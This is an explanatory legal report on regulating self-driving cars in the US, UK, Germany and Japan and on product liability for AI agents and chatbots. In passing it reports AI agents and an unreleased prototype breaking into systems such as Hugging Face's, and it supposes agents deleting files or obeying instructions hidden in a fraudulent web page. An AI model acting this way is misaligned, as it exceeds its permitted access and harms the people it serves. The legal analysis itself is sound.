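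The DMV's power over a company's permit is a much larger threat, and the DMV can restrict a permit to different degrees. It can cut the number of cars, keep them out of an area, limit their hours or require a human test driver in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

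California lacks a modest penalty for an isolated offence. A regulator is unlikely to shrink a fleet because one car made an illegal U-turn, so the company may face no consequence. The state has begun to fill this gap for one kind of conduct. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new penalty for companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

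Another part of AB 1777 regulates the company directly as a fleet operator, without relying on an imaginary driver. Local emergency officials can send manufacturers an electronic message that closes an area, and each company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. A company that breaks these rules may have its permit restricted or suspended.

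Nobody appears to have published a count of the notices issued since July, so how much police use them is unclear. A count would also understate the offences, because an officer has to see each one. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly describes driverless cars that stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco's traffic lanes, some of them for hours. The paper says the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, partly because most happened late at night, when few people were around to notice. The DMV can act without waiting for the police, by questioning a company after any credible report, including one from a member of the public or a video posted online.

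### Correcting bad driving with a recall

A state can punish a traffic offence, but NHTSA can have the software changed nationwide. In several recent cases, it has treated bad driving as a vehicle defect, as it would bad brakes.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Waymo said it had already updated its software. But on 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, reported evidence of 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to TechYes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles that December. If 19 human drivers had passed those buses, each could have been ticketed, and NHTSA would have had no reason to get involved.

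A second case shows the federal and state systems acting on the same fault. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 13 incidents around freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. On 12 June the company reported a safety recall covering 3,871 units of its driving system. NHTSA's acknowledgement, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), files the problem under the vehicle's electrical system, although a police officer would have called it ignoring a road closure.

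A recall like this is done through a software correction, without taking the cars to a garage. Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it could send the correction to all of them.

A company's correction also has to work. In November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones and said that earlier restrictions and corrective measures had followed similar incidents on 18 May.

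*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To bring back driverless trips, it must show the DMV that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. After California's order, Waymo also limited its freeway service in other markets while it reviewed its performance.

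The two agencies have different tools. NHTSA's recall made the company responsible for repairing a product. The DMV could bar the cars from a particular kind of road until the company showed that the repair had worked, much as a court might limit what a driver may do after repeated offences. The evidence doesn't show that the state succeeded where the federal recall had failed, because the DMV had also imposed restrictions after the May incidents, and neither those restrictions nor the recall prevented the November incidents.

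California's rules also connect federal product regulation to state permission to drive. A manufacturer that reports a safety defect to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy on the same day. If a recall of the driving system is still open, the DMV may immediately suspend the permit for the affected vehicles.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, H.R. 7390, would change how the federal government and the states divide authority over self-driving cars. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced the bill on 5 February 2026, and the House referred it to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs. It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

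The bill, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would prohibit a manufacturer from selling an automated driving system, or a vehicle with one, unless it had developed a safety case. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence that support the manufacturer's own conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, the hazards engineers considered and the standards they used to judge its performance. The Department of Transportation would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this into a formal safety standard.

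The manufacturer would also have to explain how the system meets a list of competencies. The system would have to be able to detect pedestrians and cyclists, respond to emergency vehicles and school buses, come to a safe stop when it can't continue, and comply with state and local traffic law. That last requirement would make the ability to follow conduct rules part of a product rule. For example, state law would still require stopping at a red light, but the manufacturer would also have to show that the car can do so before selling it.

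A car that is able to obey traffic law may still break it occasionally, just as a competent driver sometimes gets a ticket. A car that runs one red light in a million might still have a good safety case. The bill would let the federal government fine a manufacturer for selling a system without a safety case, but it sets no penalty for individual traffic offences.

It would also address the foot brake requirement that was a problem for Google in 2016. Federal standards could no longer require a car that never has a human driver to include controls meant only for one. Passengers would instead need a way to tell the car to stop safely and let them out.

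States could no longer ban the manufacture or sale of an automated driving system, or its introduction into interstate commerce, if the manufacturer had developed a safety case. They also could no longer require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, as California does now. Reports would go to a national database that state agencies could use, with limits on what they could make public. States would keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety inspections, congestion, insurance and general consumer protection. Injured people could still bring ordinary lawsuits after a crash.

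The best argument for the bill is that the same software drives in many places. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, and it makes little sense for each state to demand its own proof that a car can recognise a pedestrian. Most states also lack a regulator with California's experience, so a federal requirement could raise standards in states that now require very little. The bill's stated aims include road safety, American jobs and keeping the country's lead in self-driving technology.

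The main argument against it is that the manufacturer would both write and judge the safety case. The department could ask to see the document, but the bill does not require the manufacturer to wait for approval before selling the car. California's DMV reviews a company's safety case before granting a permit, and may consult outside experts. A state that relied on the federal system would also learn about serious crashes later, because manufacturers would have 30 days, and sometimes longer, to report them.

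The hardest question is whether California could keep its permits. The state could argue that a permit controls where and how a car operates, not whether a company may sell it. A manufacturer could reply that refusing a permit to a robotaxi company amounts to prohibiting its product "in part", which the bill forbids. The list of powers states would keep includes traffic law but does not mention permits for automated driving, so a court could decide either way.

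The answer would determine how much effect California's notices have. Police could probably still issue them, since they enforce traffic law. But a notice carries no fine, and its only force comes from the DMV's power over the permit. If the bill took that power away, an officer could still record that a robotaxi had run a red light, but the manufacturer could keep operating as before.

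## What changes when the law names a company in place of the driver?

California added its notices to a traffic code written for human drivers. In Britain, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets the government authorise a car to drive itself only if a company is responsible for how it drives. Most of the Act had yet to take effect in December 2026, so there is little evidence about how well it works.

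### The company, the person in the car and the operator

The responsible company is the "authorised self-driving entity", or the authorised company for short. It must make sure the car keeps meeting the legal standard for self-driving. It could be a carmaker or a software developer, as long as it has a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job. A public register will name the company responsible for each authorised vehicle.

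Some self-driving features need a person in the car who could take over. While the car drives itself, that person is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way it drives, so they get no fine or penalty points if the car speeds, cuts in too closely or fails to signal.

The immunity covers only the driving. A drunk user-in-charge still commits an offence, because the law otherwise treats that person as the driver. They are also responsible for an unpaid toll, or for leaving a car that has parked illegally. They lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

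The car can also hand the driving back by issuing a "transition demand", a warning that the person must take control by a set time. The warning must be noticeable to anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, and must leave them enough time to prepare. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the time runs out. After that the immunity ends, even if the person has not touched the wheel. But the car must still deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, and that person is not to blame for an offence that results from the car's failure to do so.

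Other features don't need anyone in the car who can drive. A licensed operator must oversee those journeys and is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. A robotaxi company might be both the authorised company and the licensed operator.

### How safe the car has to be

To get authorisation, a car must be able to travel "safely and legally" without anyone watching the road. The government judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car might be authorised for motorways but not for city centres. This is stricter than the American SELF DRIVE bill, which would let the manufacturer make that judgement itself.

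"Legally" means an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules, so one mistake would not necessarily make a car fail. For safety, ministers must write principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The average driver probably falls short of that standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The draft principles include anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users, according to *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology association.

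The Act also covers a car that breaks a traffic rule when there is no driver to prosecute. A car commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person were in control. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary person's state of mind, so they never have to look for knowledge or intent in the software. This works well for speeding, which is an offence whatever the driver was thinking.

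### One speeding car, two versions

Suppose the whole Act is in force. A camera catches a car driving itself at 38 miles per hour in a 30 zone, and nobody gets hurt.

In the first version, the car is privately owned and its owner is in the driver's seat. British police normally write to a speeding car's registered keeper, who must say who was driving. The owner can reply that the car was driving itself, but to rely on the immunity in court they would have to prove it, so the car's records matter a great deal. They would also have to show that no request from the car to take over had expired. An owner who took over at 38 miles per hour and braked promptly has still done nothing wrong, but one who carried on at that speed for another mile has committed an ordinary speeding offence.

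Once it is clear that the car was driving itself, the investigation moves to the authorised company. The transport secretary, in practice through officials, can demand documents and data, and can require the company to produce an employee for questioning. Officials can then use several sanctions:

- A compliance notice orders the company to make similar infractions less likely, for instance by correcting its speed-limit data.
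- A redress notice orders it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or even annoyance to other road users.
- A monetary penalty notice is a fine, with a maximum that ministers can tie to the company's turnover.
- The government can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, and a single infraction is enough to give it the power to do so.

The company can respond before any of these takes effect, except in an urgent suspension, and can appeal to a tribunal afterwards.

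In the second version, the car is a driverless taxi, and the passenger in the back has no responsibility for its speed. Officials can investigate both the authorised company and the licensed operator, but the authorised company answers for the infraction unless the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules "wholly caused" it. Suppose those rules require the operator to withdraw any taxi whose speed-limit map is out of date, and a controller ignores the alert. If that was the only cause, officials can send compliance, redress and penalty notices only to the operator, though they could still restrict or suspend the car's authorisation. If the software also misread a speed sign, both companies may get notices.

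| | Private car with a user-in-charge | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | No penalty, unless the time to take over had run out | No duty |
| Authorised company | Must supply information; may have to fix the fault, compensate people or pay a penalty; may lose the authorisation | The same, unless the operator's breach was the whole cause |
| Licensed operator | Not involved | Must supply information; may face notices and a penalty for its own breach; may lose its licence |

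Unlike California's notices, these sanctions include a fine for a single offence, but officials don't have to impose one. The Act requires them to have arrangements for spotting such incidents and deciding what to do, and they could decide that one car travelling at 38 miles per hour needs no action. A redress notice could be useful when robotaxis block traffic for hours without hitting anyone, a problem California has struggled with.

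Police will also be able to send a stop order to the car's equipment, if the equipment could reasonably be expected to receive it. They will be able to seize a car that has committed an infraction if they think this is necessary to find out who is responsible or to prevent another infraction.

### When hiding a danger is a crime

In Britain, an infraction leads to the notices and penalties above, but the company doesn't get a criminal record because its car was speeding. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) is therefore not quite right in describing British manufacturers and software developers as directly liable for offences that result from the way a car drives.

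The company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or leaves out information that the rules or an official notice require. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A senior manager who agrees to the offence also commits it. So does the person the company nominated to be responsible for the information, unless they took all reasonable precautions to prevent the offence.

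Suppose a company finds that its cars often miss temporary speed limits outside schools, and leaves this out of a required report. One of its cars then speeds past a school and kills a child. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years, because the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of that kind of accident. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions to get the report right.

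This duty of candour addresses what Shavell saw as the main weakness of regulation, that regulators know too little about particular risks. The maker of a self-driving car has the test results and driving data, and a regulator depends on the maker to share them.

### What is in force in December 2026

The part of the Act that creates authorised companies, licensed operators, sanctions and the candour offences is not in force. The UK Parliament's published text still marks it as "prospective". The government can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles, and consultation on the draft closed only in September. Without an authorised car, nobody can be a user-in-charge or claim the immunity. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, says the government aims to put the whole scheme into operation in 2027.

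Some smaller parts of the Automated Vehicles Act have taken effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and software since 1 January 2026. A permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses followed on 15 May, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not advertise a car to the public as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has recognised it as such.

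The permit scheme started without its own fines because the section providing for them was left out. Permits can last up to five years, though the first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert. The national government grants them, but a taxi service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority. If the authority doesn't reply within six weeks, the law treats its silence as consent. In London, the authority is Transport for London (TfL). The London Assembly Transport Committee argues in *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that TfL should control the permits itself.

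Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, but not under the scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that their cars have ordinary private hire licences, and that each has a licensed driver who stays legally responsible for the car even while the software drives. At the time, no company in London had completed even the first stage of getting a driverless permit.

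### Paying the victim first

Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). For now it applies only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Once the 2024 Act is fully in force, it will apply to authorised vehicles instead.

Suppose a listed car is driving itself when it hits a cyclist, who loses £200,000 in earnings and medical costs. To claim from the car's insurer, the cyclist has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the car had a defect. If the cyclist was partly at fault, the insurer pays less. The person in the driver's seat can claim for their own injuries too, unless the accident was wholly due to their carelessness in letting the car drive itself when they shouldn't have.

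The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, such as the maker of a faulty sensor. But it has to prove its case under the ordinary rules, so the difficult argument about what went wrong still takes place. That argument is between companies with lawyers and engineers, and it happens after the cyclist has been paid.

The owner also has some responsibilities. If an accident happens because the owner failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, the insurer still pays the cyclist but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

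The scheme is good for victims, but it may do less to make cars safer. If insurers can rarely prove a defect, they pass the cost of bad software on to car owners through premiums. Insurers could still charge more for models that crash often, which would give manufacturers an indirect reason to improve them.

### Germany and Japan

Germany divides the driver's role among several parties. Its Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, allows cars without drivers in approved areas. The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment, protect the car's electronics from attack and show that the car can follow traffic rules on its own. The owner must maintain the car, store its data and make sure someone carries out technical supervision.

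The technical supervisor must be a human being but needn't be in the car. They can switch off the self-driving system. When the car gets stuck, they can also approve a manoeuvre it proposes, such as crossing a solid white line to pass a broken-down lorry. The supervisor doesn't steer and doesn't have to watch the car constantly.

If the speeding car were in Germany, punishing the supervisor would make little sense, because they didn't choose its speed. The German law has no equivalent of the British company that answers for each infraction. Regulators would mainly have to ask whether the manufacturer or owner had failed in their own duties, or whether the car should keep its approval. Compensation is simpler, because the owner is strictly liable for injuries and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

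Japan puts more of the responsibility on whoever runs the service. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has required operators of driverless vehicles to get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The operator submits a plan for where and how the vehicles will run, and appoints a supervisor who is on board or monitoring remotely. The commission can order changes, or suspend or revoke the permit.

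The first permit went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where a local company ran small carts along about two kilometres of former railway line at up to 12 kilometres per hour. If a cart had gone too fast, the company could have taken it out of service but would have needed the developer to correct the software. That is a good reason for the law to name the developer as well, as Britain's does.

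### Could AI agents have the same scheme?

Interface recommends the British approach as a model for AI agents. It argues that responsibility should move from the user to the developer as the user loses control. It proposes five levels of autonomy, with the user mostly responsible at the lowest two and the developer bearing more of the liability at the highest.

Authorising an AI agent would be harder than authorising a self-driving car. Driving is a single activity, and a British authorisation lists the places and conditions in which a car may drive itself. A general-purpose agent might book a gym class and then file a tax return, so a regulator would have no comparable list of conditions to test. The problem is smaller for a narrow agent, such as one that only reorders stock for a shop.

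Traffic law also gives the British scheme detailed rules to apply to the car. Many of an agent's tasks have no such rules, and where an offence exists, it often depends on state of mind. If legislators copied the British assumption that nothing can be proved about state of mind, speeding would still count as an infraction, but hacking and false police tips mostly would not, because those offences require intent or knowledge. Legislators would have to write new rules based on what the agent did, such as a ban on entering a computer system without permission, regardless of intent.

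Prior authorisation is easier to enforce for cars on a road than for AI agents. Once the Act is fully in force, using a car with neither a driver nor licensed oversight will be a crime, and police will be able to see and seize the car. But almost anyone can start an agent on a rented server with a downloaded model. Approval before sale would also have missed the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and it can't cover tools that a customer adds later.

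A car is also easy to trace, because its number plate can be looked up in a register to find the company. Hugging Face had to report its intruder to the police without knowing whose it was. Interface suggests identifiers for agents and compulsory logs of what they do, and some American bills would create registers. But an identifier helps only if the agent carries it, and someone planning a crime would have good reason to remove it.

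The case for applying this approach to AI agents is stronger when they run on their developer's own servers, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent does. The developer can already trace what the agent does, restrict it and switch it off. A law could make the developer responsible in advance, so that victims would not have to work out which of several firms was at fault. Compulsory insurance could pay victims first, as it does for cars, though insurers might struggle to set a price when one faulty agent could harm thousands of people at once.

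The five levels might be harder to use than they look. The British Act has one threshold, although Interface presents it as based on levels of autonomy. The threshold is whether a car can drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching, and a car that meets it either needs a user-in-charge or doesn't. With clear lines like these, people know in advance who is responsible. But an agent can move between levels during a single task, so the user and developer could argue about which level applied when it made a mistake.

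The British rules on handing back control would be more useful. Many agents ask for approval before a payment, and a developer might argue that a user who clicked "approve" took responsibility for it. Under rules like Britain's, the request would count only if the user could notice it and had enough time to respond. A pop-up that hid the price would not make the user responsible. The agent would also have to stay safe if the user did not answer.

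The duty of candour might be the easiest part to borrow, because it doesn't require a number plate or a complete list of what an agent may do. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose their agents' break-ins in 2026. If the law required such reports and had a similar offence, a company that left out a break-in it knew about would commit a crime, and so would a senior manager who agreed to leave it out.

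## When does product liability make the maker pay for what an AI does?

Britain plans to name a company responsible for each self-driving car before the car carries anyone. Almost no AI agents have such a company, so a person harmed by an agent has to find a claim in ordinary liability law. Product liability is the obvious claim to consider because it makes the manufacturer pay without the injured person having to prove carelessness.

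Under product liability, the maker pays only if the agent is a product, it had a defect, the defect caused the harm, the law compensates that kind of harm, and the maker has no defence. American courts have not settled whether an agent is a product. A new EU directive treats it as one, but leaves out most of the financial harm that an agent is likely to do.

### Is an AI agent a product?

In the United States, product sellers face strict liability, while service providers usually owe only reasonable care. As Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, courts drew this line partly to protect professionals such as doctors, accountants and travel agents. One California court described a service as "no more than direct human action or human performance".

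An AI agent that books flights does a travel agent's job, but without direct human action. It isn't much like a traditional product either. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gave a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products. A later edition defines products as tangible goods, plus things such as electricity that people buy and use in a similar way.

Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products. In lawsuits over violent video games, they said the cassette or disc could be a product but the story on it could not. Courts have disagreed about software. In 2022 a Florida trial court let someone hit by a Lyft driver sue over the company's app as a product, because the complaint was that the app had distracted the driver. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal court in California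 allowed product liability claims over how several social media platforms worked.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people and celebrities. He died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the constitutional right to free speech protected it.

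On 21 May 2025 the court let her product liability claims go ahead. It ruled that the app was a product where her claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". She could therefore sue over the lack of age checks and over the designers' making the characters imitate human mannerisms. The conversations had done the harm, but the court reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible.

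The ruling came at a stage when a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Garcia had not yet had to prove that the app was defective or that it caused her son's death. The court also postponed the free speech question, saying it was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

On that point the court relied on a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. She asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a social media company hands its decisions about posts to an AI tool. The lack of a human decision, which makes conduct rules hard to apply to AI, could also weaken a company's claim that the output is its protected speech. Speech should be an even weaker defence for the maker of an agent, because an action such as deleting a folder doesn't express an idea.

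No higher court reviewed the ruling. The trial court refused to certify an appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

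### Since *Garcia*

No later court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. The order that grouped California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) only puts similar claims before one judge. The group had twelve cases in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without enough safety testing and of giving it a "sycophantic design". KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that families were still pursuing OpenAI in a San Francisco court around the start of December.

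The question also remains open in two federal cases. In April 2026 a judge let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide continue, but OpenAI's motion concerned a similar case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In September OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

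Lawyers disagree about how far *Garcia* will reach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, presents it as confirmation that courts are extending the reasoning of the social media cases to AI. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) also connects it to those cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) is more doubtful, because courts have typically treated software as a service. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the ruling among several early wins that may give plaintiffs "false hope".

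The distinction between design and ideas should fit claims about agents better than claims about chatbots. Someone whose files an agent deleted is complaining about what the software did, much like the person hit by the Lyft driver. But *Garcia* is one trial court's ruling under Florida law, and other courts don't have to follow it. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the question by treating AI systems as products.

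Sharkey would instead let a product claim proceed when it arises from something that exposes society to grave, widespread harm, because the scale of AI's possible harm makes strict rules worthwhile. This test works well for an agent that breaks into hospitals, but less well for one that ruins a single customer's holiday. The same software could do both, and it would be odd to treat it as a product in only one of the lawsuits.

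### Which kind of defect?

Once a court accepts that the agent is a product, the injured person must show a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The maker is liable even if it ran its factory with great care.

A customer whose agent wiped the wrong folder might argue that the bad run was a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, because the developer never planned it. The developer would reply that every customer uses the same model, so the customer's copy was no different from the others. The developer probably has the better argument, so the customer would have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective.

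Courts have two main tests for whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Suppose someone asks a shopping agent for one box of nappies and it orders 40. An ordinary consumer wouldn't expect that, so the test favours the customer. But suppose a fraudulent shop hides instructions in its web page, and the agent follows them and pays for goods that don't exist. Most people have no idea how well an agent should resist this trick, so the test gives no clear answer. The test could also protect customers less over time, as people hear about agents' mistakes and come to expect them.

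Most American courts now use some version of the risk-utility test for designs, which asks whether a design's benefits outweigh its risks. The strictest version requires the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger. In the terms of Shavell's accident model, the maker should have adopted the alternative if its extra cost, c, was less than the harm it would have prevented:

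c < (p₀ − p₁)h

Here p₀ is the probability of an accident with the existing design, p₁ is the probability with the alternative, and h is the harm an accident causes.

Suppose an agent tidies a million hard drives a year and permanently deletes the wrong folder once in every 10,000 jobs. If each of those 100 accidents costs a customer $2,000, the total is $200,000. A recycle bin that kept deleted files for 30 days would let 90 of those customers recover their files, saving them $180,000. If the bin cost the developer $50,000 a year, leaving it out would look like a design defect. If it cost $500,000, the design would pass the test, and all 100 customers would bear their own losses.

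Purchases are harder to assess because interruptions make an agent less useful. An agent that asked permission for every carton of milk would prevent most bad purchases, but few people would want it. A better design might ask only about unusually large orders. The customer with 40 boxes of nappies could point to that design and would have a strong case on this question.

The test also affects which faults are worth suing over. An expert can say what it would cost to add a spending limit or a recycle bin, because both are ordinary software. It is much harder to prove that a developer could have trained the model to make fewer mistakes, and at what price. Both claims need an expert, who will cost more than $2,000, so a customer who lost one folder is unlikely to sue alone.

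Inadequate warnings are the third possible defect, and courts usually ask whether the maker's warnings were reasonable. The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Sharkey points out that a developer cannot test a model before release, record the results and then ignore dangers that appear in use.

### Causation, losses and defences

Causation is often easier to prove for an agent than for a chatbot. In the chatbot cases, a person read the output and then acted, so the defendant can argue that the person's own decision caused the harm. When an agent deletes a folder, nobody makes a decision between the output and the loss, and a log may record the exact command.

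The court in *Garcia* noted that a plaintiff can't blame the harm on a poor warning if they didn't read it or already knew the danger. Many people click through AI warnings without reading them, so a claim about the design will often be safer for the plaintiff.

A model developer may be liable even when other companies contributed to the harm. Sharkey draws on a Supreme Court case about turbines that became dangerous once somebody added asbestos parts. The Court held that the turbine maker could have a duty to warn about those parts even though it had not supplied them. By analogy, a model developer might have to warn about a dangerous tool that it knows customers connect to its model. Courts also hold component makers liable for defective components, so a developer can't escape liability merely because another company built the finished agent.

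The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. American product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally refuse product claims for purely financial losses and leave buyers to rely on their contracts. In the case of the 40 boxes of nappies, the agent may be a defective product, but the customer has lost only money. Claims for deleted files are less certain because American courts have not agreed on whether data counts as property.

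The developer may also argue in its defence that the customer misused the agent or was partly to blame, for example by giving it access to a whole drive when it needed one folder. In California, AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The developer's terms of service may limit what it owes for financial losses, but courts are much less willing to enforce such terms against someone who was physically injured.

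### Software becomes a product in the EU

In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and counts all software as a product, including AI systems. This applies whether the software runs on the customer's laptop or the developer's servers. Companies that are providers under the EU AI Act count as manufacturers under the directive, as does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand.

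Under the directive, information is still not a product, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for a mistake in an e-book. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information, and the directive doesn't settle whether that's right. The argument would be much harder to make when an AI deletes or buys something.

The directive also leaves out free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. If a company builds a commercial agent on a free model of this kind, the company is liable for defects in the model, but the volunteers who made it are not.

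The new rules cover products that companies first supply or use commercially after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 law continues to cover older products. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It is unclear how many had done so by early December. In a country that misses the deadline, victims would mostly have to rely on the old national rules, because an EU directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law reflects it.

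### What the maker must answer for

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the directive's test is based on what the public at large is entitled to expect. A company can't make a dangerous agent safe by listing everything that might go wrong. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. That could help a customer who, after many approval requests in one day, clicked "approve" without reading the latest one.

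Courts must consider a product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that could behave unexpectedly should remain liable for its harmful behaviour. A developer therefore can't defend itself merely by saying that nobody told the agent to delete the photos.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This makes sense for a bicycle that rusts because a customer left it in the rain, but software makers often keep control of their products through updates. The directive therefore removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, including a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. It doesn't require companies to provide updates, but a company that could have fixed a dangerous fault and didn't may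 have to pay.

Someone else can become the manufacturer by substantially modifying the product outside the original maker's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

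An employer who fills in a recruitment template is probably not doing this, because the platform designed the template for that use. A company that modifies a customer-service agent so that it operates the locks in a block of flats might be doing so. Fine-tuning, training an existing model further for a new task, could lead to more disputes. If the developer authorised the change, it may still have been within the developer's control, but merely making a change technically possible doesn't count as consent.

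The directive also treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it. An agent that went on sale in 2025 could therefore come under the directive after a major update in 2027, though a routine bug fix would not have that effect.

If a defective model makes a whole agent defective, the victim can claim full compensation from either the model's developer or the company that built the model into the agent. The two companies can dispute their shares of the compensation afterwards. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the other company's design or instructions.

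### Proving it

A victim in the EU must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present this evidence in a form people can understand, which matters if it consists of thousands of pages of an agent's logs.

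The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company failed to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes failing to keep a log that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's own example is a glass bottle that explodes.

If the victim proves a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused the harm.

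Another presumption could be more important for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that the defect or effect is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why that makes the case hard to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The company can also avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. What the company itself knew makes no difference. A developer could argue that nobody could have predicted a strange deletion by its agent. The victim could answer that the defect was letting the agent delete files permanently without a check, and that everyone knew this was risky. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product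 if they can show that this serves the public interest.

Under the directive, a company can't use its contract to exclude liability or reduce what it owes because a third party helped cause the harm. If a fraudster's web page tricks a defective agent into wiping someone's photos, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. But the court may reduce that amount if the victim was at fault, for instance by failing to install a safety update.

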